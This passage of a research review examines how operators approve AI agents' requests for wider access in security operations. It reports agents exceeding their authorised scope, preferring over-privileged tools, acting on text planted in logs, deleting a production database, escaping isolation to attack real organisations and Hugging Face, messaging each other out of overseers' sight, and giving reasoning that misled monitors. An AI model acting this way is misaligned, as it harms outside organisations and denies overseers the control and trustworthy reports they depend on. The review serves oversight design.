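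The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a check mark. Participants also tended to verify the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere.

In the ledger study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. One likely reason is that the ledger's statements were correct and came from a record the agent could not write to. Nobody has tested what happens when the ledger is wrong. Hossain and colleagues want reviewers to be tested with deliberately false or incomplete summaries, because a mistake stated confidently could produce the same misplaced trust. Until that is tested, it seems safer to leave check marks off approval prompts and put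 the evidence next to each statement.

### Whether to show the agent's reasoning

Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises companies to show the agent's reasoning. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* says that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources and possible consequences. It recommends storing all of this and highlighting the main factors. Reasoning can help operators spot a bad request. For example, an operator would probably refuse to grant administrator access if the agent wrote that it was following an instruction in a log entry.

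*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning can omit what drove its answer, so an agent's explanation in an approval prompt may be incomplete. The paper therefore recommends testing a record of reasoning by changing something and comparing the results, rather than judging the record by reading it. A security operations center could do a simple version by rerunning the agent without a suspicious log entry it had read. If the agent no longer requests administrator access, the entry probably caused the request, whatever reason the agent gave. Agents vary from run to run, so a single rerun would not be conclusive.

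Reasoning can also persuade people without informing them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that even wrong explanations often make a model seem more reliable, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

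| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this for one-sided arguments, but less clearly for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones. People shown arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of those, so a seven-point gap could be due to chance. People who found the full reasoning helpful were also easily convinced. They accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per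 cent correctly.

These participants mostly could not check the answers to the exam problems, but an operator can often check the facts behind an access request. That is a reason for the prompt to give the facts more space than the agent's argument. Operators may not read long reasoning anyway. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1 per cent of practitioners said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or cut their review of it short because of time, fatigue or too much information.

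On balance, an approval prompt should include the agent's reason in one line, labelled as the agent's claim and placed below the recorded facts. Anyone investigating the request can click through to the full reasoning. A short reason is useful because the operator can compare it with the record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend software that flags mismatches between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. For the largest requests, it is worth trying to include arguments for and against approval, provided a separate model writes them from the trusted record. Nobody has tested this on approval prompts.

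### Two prompts for the suspicious login

A poor prompt for the login case might read: "The agent needs administrator access to finish the investigation. Allow or deny?" It presents the agent's claim as fact and omits the operator's restriction, the number of accounts and the planted text. The word "needs" also puts pressure on the operator to agree.

A better prompt could contain the lines below. The last column gives the support for including each one.

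| Line | Text on the screen | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Read the login records and this laptop's log for the past week. Change nothing." | Experiment, tested together with a full log |
| Request | Administrator role on the staff account system, for the agent's own account | Experiment: exact details went with fewer unsafe approvals |
| Access now | Can read the login records and this laptop's log; can add to the case file | Official guidance |
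| What this would add | Power to reset passwords and change access rights for all 1,200 employees | Reports of file mishandling; no experiment on this line alone |
| Duration | No end date | Official guidance |
| Reversibility | You can remove the role later, but not recall any data the agent has copied | Interviews and official guidance |
| What led here | The agent read a log entry worded as an instruction, read 14 more entries, and made this request [open entry] | Experiment, but the interval includes no effect |
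| Missing from the record | The laptop's log has no entries from 1:10 to 1:40 | Design principle; participants in a small study valued seeing what was missing |
| Agent's reason (unverified) | "Needed to finish the investigation" | Mixed evidence |

The software should fill in every line of the table except the last from its own records. A real screen could put the instruction, the request and the events that led to it at the top, and the rest below in smaller type. No experiment has tested this layout or the prompt as a whole.

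The text takes about half a minute to read. In the ledger study, each decision took around 17 to 22 seconds longer with the fullest screens than with the short description. Over 50 prompts in a night, that would add 14 to 19 minutes, and the operator would probably stop reading long before the fiftieth. A prompt this detailed makes sense only for rare, consequential requests. When an agent requests access to another day of the same log, one line naming the log and the dates is enough, if the operator needs to see a prompt at all.

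## Requests for wider access and the pressure to approve them

An operator who reads a complete and accurate prompt can still feel pressure to approve the request. In the login case, the investigation is half finished, it is two in the morning, and granting the administrator role is the quickest way to get the agent working again. Some of this pressure comes from how agents behave when they reach a limit, and some from how the request is designed.

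### Why agents ask for more

Agents most often request wider access because a step in their task is blocked. They tend to look for another way to do it, which may need more access or carry more risk. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they cannot finish a task without going outside their scope. Eight models received 30 web-security tasks of the kind that companies hire testers to do, along with instructions on what was off limits. The right response was always to stop and report. Agents broke the limits in 558 of 1,440 runs (39 per cent), with rates from 13 to 66 per cent depending on the model. Setting out the limits in a formal brief instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

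These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, where agents can complete most tasks within their scope. A model also judged most of the runs and flagged some that a human expert cleared. Correcting for this gives rates of roughly 4 to 62 per cent. The model with the lowest rate completed only 12 per cent of the tasks even without limits, so it may have stayed in scope partly because it didn't get far. Still, an agent that stops at a limit and asks has done better than many in this test, and a good interface should make asking worthwhile.

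Vague tasks are another cause. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, that they could finish without exceeding their authority. Each task had two versions, identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorised. In one comparison, Claude Code went out of scope 17.1 per cent of the time without the passage and never with it.

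Stating the scope worked much better here than in *ScopeBench*, most likely because these agents had an authorised way to finish. A clear scope seems to prevent a good deal of overreach, but operators shouldn't rely on it once an agent is stuck.

Out-of-scope rates also varied with the software around the model. Qu and colleagues found rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent with OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before continuing, and 5.4 to 27.7 per cent with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which they tested with permission checks off.

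Planted instructions can also lead an agent to request wider access. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, includes cases where someone gets an agent to ask for credentials it should not use. If the planted log entry caused the request in the login case, the intruder is in effect asking for the administrator role.

An agent's explanation for requesting wider access may be least informative when the agent is under pressure to finish. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), such agents shift from applying the rules to justifying exceptions, while their explanations stay fluent and plausible. An operator therefore can't judge from the quality of the explanation whether the agent needs the access.

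### The pull of more powerful tools

An agent may also choose wide access because it is available. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) use the term "over-privileged tool selection" for using a tool with more access when one with less would do. For example, an agent checking a calendar might skip the calendar reader and use a tool that can also open the user's email and files.

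The researchers wrote 544 scenarios, each with three tools that had limited access and three that had more. Two models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the job. The agent had up to five turns, and its calls to the limited tools could fail with a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The main measure was how often an agent used a tool with more access while it still had a limited one left to try.

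Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Server and cloud tasks, which are the closest to security work, produced some of the highest rates. Newer models have replaced several of those tested and may behave differently.

Temporary failures made even a careful model much more likely to use powerful tools unnecessarily. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to one after a single limited tool had failed, and in another 35, after two had failed. About nine in ten of its unnecessary uses of a powerful tool therefore followed a fault that didn't require more access to fix.

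This is a strict standard, since an engineer might also give up on a third tool after watching two fail. The agents were free to use all six tools, so the study measures which ones they chose, not which ones they requested. But agents with the same preference would make unnecessary requests wherever the powerful tool needs approval.

Ordinary safety training did little to stop agents from choosing tools with more privileges than they needed. One method raised the share of harmful tasks that a small Mistral model refused from 0 to 79.5 per cent, but only lowered the model's rate of over-privileged selection from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. For a small Qwen model, that rate rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Telling agents to prefer limited tools helped at first, but less after tools had failed. Training aimed directly at over-privileged selection worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 per cent.

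An approval prompt should show what the agent tried just before requesting wider access, and how it failed. If a query of the login records timed out and the agent then requested the administrator role, the obvious response is to retry the query. An operator who sees only "unable to complete the search" has no reason to think of that.

### Three permission designs compared

In an August 2026 experiment, Yan tested how people respond to such requests under three permission designs. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, with the tasks of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing a trip plan. Eleven of the actions were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an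 old timesheet.

The first group approved or refused every action. The second had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions outside these four kinds ran automatically.

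| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when it reached a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach, even though rules are supposed to keep people from having to decide under pressure. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that had to approve or reject each action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The difference between the other two groups could be due to chance.

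The rules failed mainly because participants set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask", which left the decision open. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The table below shows what happened to the 245 overreach actions this group faced.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

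Participants approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. In the other two groups, a person approved every such action. The automated reviewer therefore let no overreach through by itself, and people approved nearly half of what it passed to them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but in each group at least 84 per cent of the participants who saw the request approved it, and many probably welcomed the call. The order of the groups is the same when that action is excluded. Participants then approved 32 per cent of the overreach prompts when they decided on every action, 40 per cent with automated review and 61 per cent with rules.

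Other approvals are harder to explain as real preferences. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various examples. Some said "never" to an action but later set an "ask" rule that covered it. When 56 such actions came up as prompts, participants approved 24, though they may have had good reasons to reconsider.

Yan first assigned people at random among the three designs, then recruited more for the rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. Only 16 of the rules group's 35 members were randomly assigned. Those 16 still blocked 25 points less than the group whose approval was required for every action and 19 points less than the group with automated review, so the later recruits did not create the result.

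The approval rates at the prompt are harder to compare because participants with a "never" rule weren't prompted for the actions it covered. The prompts went mostly to people who had chosen not to rule those actions out, which could make the 66.8 per cent look high whatever the effect of writing rules. The figures for overreach blocked don't have this problem, because they cover all seven actions for every participant.

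Requiring approval for every action worked better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, dealt with only 18 actions, and saw overreach in more than a third of them. The session was too short to test approval fatigue well, and no real money or data was at risk.

An "ask" rule leaves the decision to whoever answers the prompt, even though it looks cautious. All three groups reported feeling in control, so the people setting the rules may not notice this weakness. Yan suggests showing them examples of actions that a rule would send back to them later. In the login case, an "ask" rule for the administrator role leaves the operator to decide at two in the morning, whereas a "never" rule would have settled the matter that afternoon.

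### How one approval becomes lasting authority

Many interfaces let users apply their answer to later requests as well as the current one. Someone tired of approving short Python scripts, for example, can write a rule that allows every command starting with "python". Because Python is a general-purpose language, the agent can then delete files or send data without asking.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code in June 2026 show how common such permissions are:

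- 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt.
- 5 per cent had allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had allowed a programming language such as Python, which comes to nearly the same thing.
- 62 per cent had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The share with a written rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. On the first reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited power to run commands, and on the second, about half did. The 62 per cent counts everyone who has ever clicked to give lasting permission, including people who may have since changed the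 setting.

Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but leaves them in the settings file. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, possibly long after the user has forgotten about them.

Michael and Roesner note that people often grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them. Wang and colleagues illustrate the damage broad access can do with the case of the programming service Replit, whose agent deleted a production database in July 2025. They trace the deletion to a configuration that let the agent change live systems during a development task.

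An administrator role with no end date would be just as dangerous in a SOC. The operator might approve it for one investigation, and the agent would still hold it a week later when it read a different log with different planted text.

### Deadlines and refusals that don't hold

Practitioners say they are strict about requests like the one in the login case. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests, and 76.6 per cent of them said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. More than half (56.1 per cent) said they would never grant root access, which gives full control of a machine.

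Fewer than half of respondents (47.7 per cent) said they read requests carefully in everyday use, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported.

Deadlines add to the pressure to approve requests. One interviewee said of a job due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything," and tested the result afterwards. Another said they often approve requests without much thought when rushing to finish. These two accounts can't show how much a deadline raises the rate of unsafe approvals, but they are a reason to doubt that people always keep to the limits they describe in a survey.

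Operators who refuse a request may not know whether the agent has complied. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent may have found an acceptable alternative. But operators who can't see what a refusal achieved have less reason to refuse the next request.

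An agent that is refused access to a password file can still try other actions that require the passwords. Preventing those actions requires a limit enforced in software, because agents in *ScopeBench* broke written limits they had received.

### Safeguards against pressure

Several interface changes could make refusing easier. The evidence for them is uneven, and none of it comes from operators deciding whether to give an agent wider access.

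| Safeguard | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Tested on people in consent dialogs; for agents, tested only with models as approvers |
| Equal buttons | Tested on people in cookie dialogs |
| A narrower option | Proposed; some products let operators edit a request |
| No countdown | Proposed, because countdowns are a known form of manipulation |
| Limits on repeated requests | Simulated, with mixed results |
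| Temporary grants | Simulated |
| A second approver | Tested on people in medical screening |
| A refusal that lets other work continue | In use; effect on operators untested |

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared approval prompts that used the agent's own description with prompts that software generated from the action itself. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. They caught 30 per cent of harmful requests with the agent's descriptions and 98 per cent with the generated prompts. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The improvement probably comes more from showing the facts than from a neutral tone, and people may respond differently from models.

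Neutral wording alone is not enough to prevent people from approving overreach. Yan's prompts described each action plainly without recommending approval, and people still approved 40 to 67 per cent of the overreach they saw. Neutral wording is still worth using, given what Böhme and Köpsell found about polite wording in consent dialogs.

Machuletz and Böhme found that a default button led people to agree to more, which supports making the approve and deny buttons equally prominent. Training operators to spot manipulative designs is a poor substitute for equal buttons. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised such a design still reported that it influenced them.

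Operators who see only "allow" and "deny" have to choose between giving too much access and stopping the work. A third button could offer a narrower option, such as 30 minutes of read access to the accountant's sign-in history in the login case. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that agents will often ask for more access than they need, but the scenarios in that study always included a limited tool that was sufficient, which real systems may lack. Software that knows which permissions exist should supply the narrower option, since an agent that prefers powerful tools may not suggest it. People may also choose this option just because it is in the middle, as they may have done with "ask" in Yan's study.

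*AI Watchdog* lists countdown timers among documented manipulative designs because they push people to act before thinking. Yan, however, proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, which go ahead when it ends unless the user cancels them. That may suit moving an email to another folder, but not granting wider access, where an unanswered request should count as refused. The prompt can give the expiry time in plain text instead of showing a running timer.

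**Repeated requests.** If an operator approves a harmful request with probability $u$ each time it appears, the chance of at least one approval in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-u)^k$$

An operator who approves 10 per cent of harmful requests would approve at least one of five attempts 41 per cent of the time, if each answer is independent. In practice, an operator who has just refused may be more likely to refuse again, or may give in to make the prompts stop.

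Kodathala and colleagues could measure limits on repeated requests within a run in seven agent systems, and none of the seven had any. With limits the researchers built themselves, repetition still won approval from a simulated human approver about half the time. A stronger rule would combine identical requests and hold back a refused one until something relevant had changed, then show the approver that change on the screen. It would also need to recognise a reworded request as the same one, which is easier if the software compares the access requested and ignores the agent's explanation.

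**Temporary grants.** Expiry dates address permissions that outlast their purpose. The elastic limits proposed by Parkinson and colleagues work this way, but their evidence comes from a simulation. Yan suggests one-time exceptions to let operators depart from a rule without rewriting it. Grants that are easy to renew could create more prompts, though, and if operators renew them by habit, the access becomes effectively permanent.

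Requiring a second person to approve each request lowers the unsafe approval rate from $u$ to $u^2$, if the two people's mistakes are independent. Two people who each approve 40 per cent of harmful requests would together approve 16 per cent. Two people as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved 86.4 per cent, would still approve about 75 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because two people reading the same misleading prompt will tend to make the same mistake, and each may count on the other to check. A second approver is therefore most useful when they review the request separately from the first.

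Refusing a request is easier when the investigation can continue without it. In the login case, the agent could keep reading the laptop's log while its request for administrator access is pending or after it has been refused. Claude Code's auto mode already works roughly like this, with the agent looking for another route after a block. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, and that legitimate work did not slow down. This evidence comes from a customer story, and software did the blocking, so it does not show that operators refuse more readily when work can continue.

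Of these eight, I would give priority to prompts written by software, a narrower option and an automatic expiry.

### The cost of refusing too much

Strict limits also stop legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 programming tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict security policy. The policy limited which websites the agents could reach, made system files read-only and removed administrator rights.

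Across all combinations, the share of tasks completed fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest fall in completed tasks and the largest rise in cost. The policy made seven tasks impossible, and without them the share completed fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Agents rarely gave up in response to the restrictions. On the tasks that were still possible, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong answer. Davidovich and colleagues looked more closely at 200 runs of one model on two tasks. The typical cost per run roughly tripled on both tasks, and they attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as rebuilding blocked software from its source code.

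These agents learned of each limit only from an ordinary system error and had nobody to ask. A refusal that gave the reason and suggested an allowed route might waste less effort, though the study did not test this. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the assigned tasks required.

In security work, refusing a justified request can also let the intruder do damage, for example if the request was to isolate the accountant's laptop.

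Organisations can partly predict where restrictions will hinder agents. Davidovich and colleagues replayed a known solution to each task under the strict policy. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, the agents' success rate hardly changed (73.8 per cent without restrictions and 71.8 per cent with them). On 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the success rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. A SOC could similarly replay a few past investigations under its proposed limits. Agents are likely to request wider access for the steps that fail, so the team can decide in advance, during the day, which of those requests to allow, narrow or rule out.

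## Whether security professionals supervise agents better

Most experiments on supervising agents have used developers, paid testers or members of the public. Trained security staff might do better, since they know their own systems and expect people to try to deceive them. But in HAT-Lab, technical experts noticed no more manipulation than anyone else. Security staff also spend most of their time on false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operation in which only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

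There is little direct evidence on whether security professionals supervise agents better. The most useful sources are a field study in one security operations center and the reports on several security tests that went wrong in 2026.

### Three kinds of work

In alert triage, an analyst decides whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it for deeper investigation. Closing is the riskier choice, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

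In containment, the operator decides what to cut off and when. Both delay and a wrong step can be expensive. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for weighing the two errors, which is to act when the probability of an attack exceeds

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of ignoring an attack. For triage they assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so an analyst should escalate anything with more than a 9 per cent chance of being real.

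The same rule gives very different probability thresholds for different containment actions. Suppose that leaving an intruder alone for another hour would cost \$50,000. If wrongly isolating the accountant's laptop would cost \$500, the operator should isolate it once the probability of an intrusion reaches 1 per cent. If the agent proposes shutting down the payroll server on payday, and a mistake would cost \$200,000, the operator should wait until the probability reaches 80 per cent. An agent may estimate the probability well, but the operator is more likely to know the costs, which depend on what the business is doing that day.

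In authorised penetration testing, a company lets testers attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. The testers are supposed to break in, so the operator learns little from seeing that an action looks hostile. The operator has to judge whether the target belongs to the company and when the test should stop.

In all of this work, an opponent can influence what the agent sees. An intruder could even plant false evidence to trick defenders into shutting down their own systems.

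### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes about 14 months of fieldwork in the security operations center of a large American university. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts and, as they learned the job, built an agent for it called the Companion. Other analysts could use it during the last four months.

For a typical alert, the Companion checks the reputation of an outside address, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and identifies the machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Its tools are read-only, so it cannot close a ticket or disable an account, but a bad run could still waste an investigation or persuade an analyst to close the ticket for a real attack.

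The analysts made every final decision. The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text, whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

The analysts did more than approve the Companion's output. It marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of tunnelling service, which looks suspicious in a log but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. Supporters of human approval have this sort of local knowledge in mind.

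Less reassuringly, the paper's figures imply that 34 of the analysts' 36 changes made a verdict less serious, and only two made one more serious. The analysts also accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. They may well have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets. The study therefore can't show whether the analysts would have caught a real attack that the Companion had called benign.

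One analyst did catch the Companion making up a suspicious web address, by asking where the address had come from. It appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding.

Being able to check the evidence quickly changed the analysts' attitude most. At first the Companion reported its lookups as text, and analysts did not trust them. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, which the model could not make up. Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the four weeks before this change, and on nearly half of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the study. The researchers also introduced a new report layout in July, so the screenshots may not explain all of the growth.

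Even when a screenshot proves that a lookup returned a certain result, analysts still have to ask what is missing, because the agent may have looked in the wrong place.

The three heaviest users thought the Companion saved them roughly 30 to 50 per cent of their time. The records support some of these estimates better than others. One user closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, which is longer than the 8 minutes they had estimated for a routine ticket but within their range for a complex one. The analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and the manual times are guesses.

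By the end, one analyst said they did not work tickets without the Companion. This suggests the tool is useful, but it also means a persistent error in it would affect nearly every ticket that analyst closed.

### When the AI verdict is wrong

A controlled experiment would give analysts a mix of right and wrong AI verdicts and compare their accuracy with that of analysts working without AI. Banstola and colleagues could not run one without disrupting the SOC. Chowdhury and Tanvir planned a suitable study with 40 participants but did not run it. Their paper describes recruitment in the past tense in places, but elsewhere it leaves the study to future work because of limited resources and ethics-review constraints.

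The reported results come from a simulation that uses fixed confidence thresholds in place of people. With one detection model, a simulated analyst who escalated only above 70 per cent confidence missed 32,490 attacks, compared with 23,693 at a threshold of 50 per cent. A stricter threshold naturally misses more attacks, so this difference is not evidence of how real analysts respond to a confidence score.

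The wider literature has the same weakness. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small share had evidence from real operations. They list a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, among the evidence from vendors and preprints. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which AI-only summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts and AI produced together could save effort and read better. This evidence does not establish how often a wrong verdict misleads a trained analyst, or how accurate that analyst would have been without it.

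The evidence is better on how often the verdicts themselves may be wrong. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Every approach wrongly closed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five approaches closed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. Having an agent review its own decision made matters worse. In one approach, this review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

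The researchers then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The system missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts, a large improvement, but the researchers had designed it after studying failures on the same alerts. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so quieter intrusions might be harder to catch.

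The system escalated 18.4 per cent of the alerts, about the same as the share that were real. Its scores imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. If only one alert in 10,000 were real, the same error rate would still leave analysts with nearly 120 false alarms for each real attack.

A triage screen should therefore list what the agent searched, over what period, and which searches found nothing. In the login case, "no other accounts affected" is much weaker evidence if the agent searched only one hour of records. A SOC could also seed test cases with false "benign" verdicts to measure how often its analysts overrule them.

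### Declared and actual scope in the 2026 incidents

The 2026 incidents happened during evaluations of how well AI models can attack computer systems, not in commercial penetration tests, but they still show how a declared scope can differ from what an agent can reach.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Each exercise asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access and did not list which systems were in scope. The people running the tests were relying on a network barrier, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

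In one case, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it was reachable. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A list of authorised targets would probably have helped.

Such a list might have done less to restrain Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In reruns, Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, but the model kept taking offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

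The instructions for OpenAI's agents allowed them to use only one specified weakness in each target, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 agents communicated anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that agents recognised that this was outside their task.

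In another incident, during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, but that did not authorise it to use every system it could reach.

### What supervisors knew and when

Anthropic's staff did not know about the incidents while they were happening. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the exercises knew that the connection was open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work without any human turns.

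On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic began checking old records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It started notifying the affected organisations on July 27. The first search missed the earliest incident, which dated from January. Staff evidently had the power to stop the tests, but nothing had prompted them to do so earlier. Anthropic thinks real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped.

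OpenAI's staff had several warnings, as OpenAI's technical report sets out.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the response |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert led responders to agents in a security evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
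| July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked credentials; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to the Hugging Face attack, which had taken place on July 11–13 | They stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. The June 27 alert is the most instructive for oversight. Responders traced it to the right source and could have recommended stopping the run, but they misjudged how serious the activity was.

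Inferring a general error rate from this would be unfair because the report covers only alerts that preceded a disaster, not the many that the same people may have dismissed correctly. The account is also OpenAI's own, because METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards and response.

Anthropic's investigators made a different mistake. In July, they concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. In September, after further tests, Anthropic decided that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and said it should not have relied solely on the models' own account. One of its automated monitors also missed the incident because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Specialists with the full record can evidently still be misled by a plausible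 explanation, at least at first.

### Checking scope before and during a test

Before a penetration test starts, the software should check that the agent cannot reach systems outside the authorised list. It can try to connect to such systems and block the test if any connection succeeds. During the test, the screen should show the exact address and owner of each authorised target next to the systems the agent has contacted. If the agent contacts anything else, the software should pause the run until a person has confirmed who owns it.

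The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board came from a set that none of its models had solved. "Not possible within the authorised scope" should be a normal result that the agent can report and the operator can accept.

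### Handover between shifts

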